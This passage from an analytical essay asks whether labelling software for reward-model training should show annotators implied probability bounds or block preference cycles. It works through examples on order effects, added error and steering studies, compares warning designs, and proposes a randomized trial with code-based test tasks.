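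Many projects would have no implied bounds to show annotators, because earlier labels put no limits on later ones when each response appears in only one pair. Dickey called it an open question whether logically related questions are common in practice, and a referee replied that some applications have them and others don't. In labelling, the developer decides how closely the questions are related by choosing how much they overlap.

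### What a display can do for annotators

People often break the laws of probability without noticing. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found frequent violations when they asked people for conditional probabilities in several controlled settings. Consistency depended on whether a question went from cause to effect or the reverse, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely. Giving people a joint probability table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. The study was about forecasting and decision-making, not AI labelling.

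A joint probability table has a cell for every combination of events. This one uses the weather questions, with P(warm) = 0.6 and P(rainy) = 0.5.

| | Rainy | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cool | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The implied bounds on "warm and rainy" are 0.1 and 0.5, and the table shows why. If an annotator enters 0.05 in the first cell, the other cells must be 0.55 for warm and dry, 0.45 for cool and rainy, and −0.05 for cool and dry to match the totals. A message saying only that the answer must be at least 0.1 would give the annotator no reason to suspect the 0.6 for warm or the 0.5 for rainy instead. The table shows all the numbers together, so it doesn't steer the annotator toward any particular correction.

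We should expect any aid that does the arithmetic for people to reduce inconsistencies, so Moskowitz and Sarin's result doesn't show whether such an aid makes answers more accurate. It could improve accuracy in two ways. Annotators would catch a typing error within seconds, while they still remember what they meant, and someone who hadn't realised that two questions were related might think harder about both.

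Dickey goes further and suggests that clients should not pay a consulting expert whose probabilities don't cohere. That may suit a consultant who gives a few important numbers and can spend an hour on them. Under the same rule, annotators paid by the item would soon learn to calculate the last answer from the others, whether or not they were shown the implied bounds.

### Early answers bind later ones

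In the football example, the person's unaided answers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. If the screen enforces the bounds and the person doesn't change earlier answers, the result depends on which question comes last.

| Last question | Answers already entered | Only answer left | Unaided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win or draw | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Draw | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Home win | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

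The chance of a draw is 0.4 if the question about it comes early and 0.1 if it comes last. These are the same three repairs that were equally small under minimal change. Showing the bounds therefore produces a minimal change, and the order of the questions determines which answer receives the whole correction.

Dickey accepts that order can matter. The same answers imply the same final bounds in any order, but people who see different intervals along the way may respond with substantially different answers.

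The problem grows with the number of questions. Suppose one doctor held all four of the average views from the Tel Aviv study (14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, in order from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years). If a form asked for them in that order and enforced the bounds, the first three answers would leave only 5% for survival beyond ten years. In the reverse order, the doctor would enter 69%, be limited to 31% for the next answer, and then have to enter 0% for both kinds of early death. Both sets of answers sum to 100%, so neither would show in the reward model's training data that the doctor's original views were inconsistent.

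Bounds can also add error on average. Suppose a person has coherent beliefs, and each unaided answer to the three football questions differs from the belief by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each answer then has an expected squared error of 0.01, for a total of 0.03. With the display, the first two answers keep their errors and the third combines them, so its expected squared error is 0.02 and the total is 0.04. Projecting the three unaided answers reduces the total to 0.02 (as long as no answer reaches 0 or 1). For k exclusive events and their union, the totals are 2k × 0.01 with the display, (k + 1) × 0.01 with no repair and k × 0.01 with projection. The total with the display is always twice the total with projection because the display discards one independent answer. When the bounds allow only one answer, the developer might as well calculate it and save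 the annotator's time.

This derivation assumes that annotators enter only what the screen allows and don't change their earlier answers. An annotator who goes back and finds the actual mistake could do better than projection.

Choices between responses depend on order in the same way. Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and an annotator gets each pair right 80% of the time. The software blocks any label that would complete a cycle.

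| Pair judged last | Accuracy on that pair, no display | Accuracy on that pair, cycles blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A and C (best and worst) | 80% | 90% |
| A and B, or B and C (neighbours) | 80% | 70% |

If the pair with the biggest difference comes last, two correct labels usually lead to a correct third, but if a neighbouring pair comes last, an earlier mistake on A and C can force a second error. With pairs in random order, overall accuracy falls slightly, from 80% to 79%, while the share of annotators whose labels contain a cycle falls from 16% to zero. A developer who monitored only cycles would wrongly conclude that the display had improved the labels.

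### Guided answers don't show who knows

Incoherence makes training data worse, but it is also evidence about the annotator. Collins and colleagues found coherence more informative when related questions were far apart. Displaying bounds removes even the need to remember earlier answers, so everyone ends up coherent. Coherence weighting then gives every annotator a weight of 1 and can't identify those who know the answer.

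The bounds may also influence people whose answers would have been within them. After an annotator enters P(A) = 0.5, the screen shows 0.5 to 1 for "home win or draw". Someone with no view about the match may choose 0.75 because it is the midpoint. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and a highlighted range is a strong cue. The developer would then receive a plausible number instead of a blank or erratic answer that would have revealed a non-attitude.

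### Steering people towards a preference model

The closest experiments on steering tested whether people would conform to an assumed model of preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a computer game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. The player earns 50 points for reaching the destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a point or two for each move. Participants learned the scoring, then chose between short paths shown in pairs.

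The researchers tried to move choices towards one of two rules. The total-score rule (called partial return in the paper) favours the path that earns more during the moves shown. The regret rule favours the path that gives up less compared with the best possible driving. The rules can disagree, for instance when a van picks up a coin but moves away from its destination. In the paper's lottery example, winning is better than losing by total score, but buying the ticket was a poor decision by regret.

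There were three kinds of intervention:

- The screen displayed each path's score or regret, without telling participants to use it.
- Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. They then answered a question that named that quantity.
- Only the question changed. In place of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

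In a later version of the training experiment, the researchers taught participants the rule in the delivery game and tested them on it in a new game set in space. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers steered towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Total-score rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
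| Display | 50 to 65 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display result is the most relevant to implied bounds. Showing people numbers they were free to ignore raised their agreement with the total-score rule by 27 percentage points. Bounds may influence annotators more, because they mark some answers as unacceptable. The other rows need more caution because the significance tests on these shares treat every choice as independent, although each of the nine or ten people in a group made about 50 choices. The tests therefore overstate how certain the smaller effects are.

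People also followed a rule they only partly accepted. After the training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the total score rule and 6.3 for the regret rule, yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of choices. In the space game, the group with lower agreement (4.8 against 6.6) followed its rule more often. A high rate of conformity is therefore weak evidence that annotators endorse the labels. The wording of the question probably explains part of this, since someone who answers "which path has the highest score so far?" is calculating and may have no preference to report.

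Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present these interventions as tools for improving preference data. They say they are trying to change only how a person uses their underlying reward function (what the person values) when choosing, not the reward function itself. They could distinguish these two effects in the delivery game because they had taught everyone the scoring. An annotator who judges which of two replies is kinder has no scoring table, so nobody could check whether a display had changed the annotator's values or only the reported judgment.

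The paper does not discuss manipulation separately, but it describes two ways that steering can go wrong. The researchers suspect that the regret training failed in the space game because of fatigue. Participants who received it found it harder to focus than those who had learned the total-score rule. In a further experiment with random events in the game, a question designed to encourage a third rule moved choices significantly towards the regret rule instead.

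Labels that fit a rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward function. Training people to judge paths by total score made their choices fit that rule much better, but the reward functions learned from those choices often led to poor driving. One reason was that the data contained too few pairs in which one path ended early. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs of this kind improved the results.

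### Where to put the check

A developer can show annotators the implied bounds before they answer, warn them after an answer that falls outside the bounds, or collect all the answers without showing any bounds and then show annotators the ones that conflict.

Warning annotators after they answer has a precedent in preference labelling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes a screen with two sliders for each response, one for support and one for opposition. The software displays the remainder as hesitation, so 30% support and 20% opposition leave 50% hesitation. If the two sliders sum to more than 100%, the screen warns the annotator that they have exceeded the limit. This check only compares the two ratings of a single response, so it can't detect preference cycles, which involve judgments of different responses.

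Labeling software should not warn annotators about every mismatch between their judgments. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each response separately on requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side. A response with lower scores can win the comparison without contradiction, because the comparison is meant to capture other qualities. Flagging such cases would push annotators to base both judgments on the same criteria, and the comparison would no longer capture those other qualities.

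| Design | Keeps an independent answer to every question | Answer most likely to change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds before the answer | No | The last | Question order affects the labels |
| Warning after the answer | Yes at first, if the software stores it | The last | Annotators may learn to avoid the warning |
| Blind answers, then all conflicts | Yes | Any of them | Extra time for each conflict |

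A warning such as "These three answers don't fit together" lets annotators choose which answer to change, unlike "This answer must be 0.9." Even with neutral wording, they will probably change the last answer most often, because it is on the screen and the others may be several clicks away. Annotators who get many warnings may also start calculating consistent answers before they respond, and then the stored first answer is no longer independent.

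Collecting blind answers first looks like the best of these designs for most labelling. The developer keeps the evidence of which annotators are coherent, can still project the original answers, and also gets each annotator's own corrections. The lottery experiments showed that people often leave a conflict in place when someone points it out, so the software should let annotators keep conflicting answers. It should store both the original and revised answers, along with the order of the questions.

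Implied bounds are useful on the second screen if the software calculates them for every answer. For the football questions, it could show that the answers would fit if the home win were 0.2, or the draw 0.1, or "home win or draw" 0.9, or if the annotator changed several of them slightly. The annotator then sees all three minimal changes at once, so the order of the questions no longer determines which one they see.

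The second screen also needs a tolerance, because noise alone will make most sets of answers slightly incoherent. In the earlier example, a person follows the Bayesian sampler and believes 0.45, 0.30 and 0.75, with N = 10 and b = 1. If the software flags every gap larger than 0.1, that person will see the second screen for about 60% of such sets. With a tolerance of 0.3, the figure is about 20%. Projection can correct the smaller gaps without taking up the annotator's time.

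Showing bounds first is still reasonable for some tasks that don't need the answers to be independent evidence of what the person thinks. If a form asks people to divide 100 points among several options, a running total helps them follow the instructions. If the task is to apply the rules of probability to known figures, as in Dickey's example, consistency is part of getting the right answer.

### A trial in reward-model labelling

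No published trial seems to have had people label data for a reward model with implied bounds on the screen. The evidence comes from forecasting aids and a delivery game, so a developer who wants to use bounds should test them first.

Computer programs would make good test material because software can check them. Annotators would see three AI-written programs for the same task. For one of them, they would give the probability that it passes every test, that it fails only on unusual inputs, and that it does one or the other. These questions have the same structure as the football example. They would also choose the better program in each of the three pairs, and the number of tests that each program passes would supply the true ranking. The trial would assign 400 annotators at random to four groups of 100:

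- no display;
- bounds before each answer;
- a warning after each answer that conflicts with earlier ones;
- blind answers, followed by a screen with every conflict.

Each annotator would complete 30 tasks, with the questions in random order. The developer would also project the answers of the group that had no display and compare them with the answers of the group that did. This comparison matters most for probabilities, because projection takes almost no effort and removes the same contradictions.

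If the display works as in the derivation above, with random errors of 0.1 per answer, the second group's total squared error should be 0.02 higher than that of the projected answers. If annotators' average errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of 0.007, so the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

Order effects should be easier to see. In the group with no display, the average answer to a question should hardly depend on whether it came first or last. For the choices, each group would complete 3,000 sets of three programs, and the last pair would contain the best and worst programs in about 1,000 of them. If blocking cycles raises accuracy on the last pair to 90% in those sets and lowers it to 70% in sets where the last pair are neighbours, the trial would easily detect the difference. Real annotators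 would probably produce fewer cycles than the 16% in that example, which would shrink the effect.

The developer would train the same reward model on each group's choices and test it on new programs. Any difference in accuracy is likely to be small, because the labels differ only where a cycle would have formed. The trial should therefore also include some comparisons between replies that differ in tone or kindness, which have no correct answer. The developer could ask the same annotators to label these again two weeks later, without showing the bounds to any group. If the guided labels agreed with the later ones less often than the unguided labels did, the bounds would have moved people away from their own judgments.
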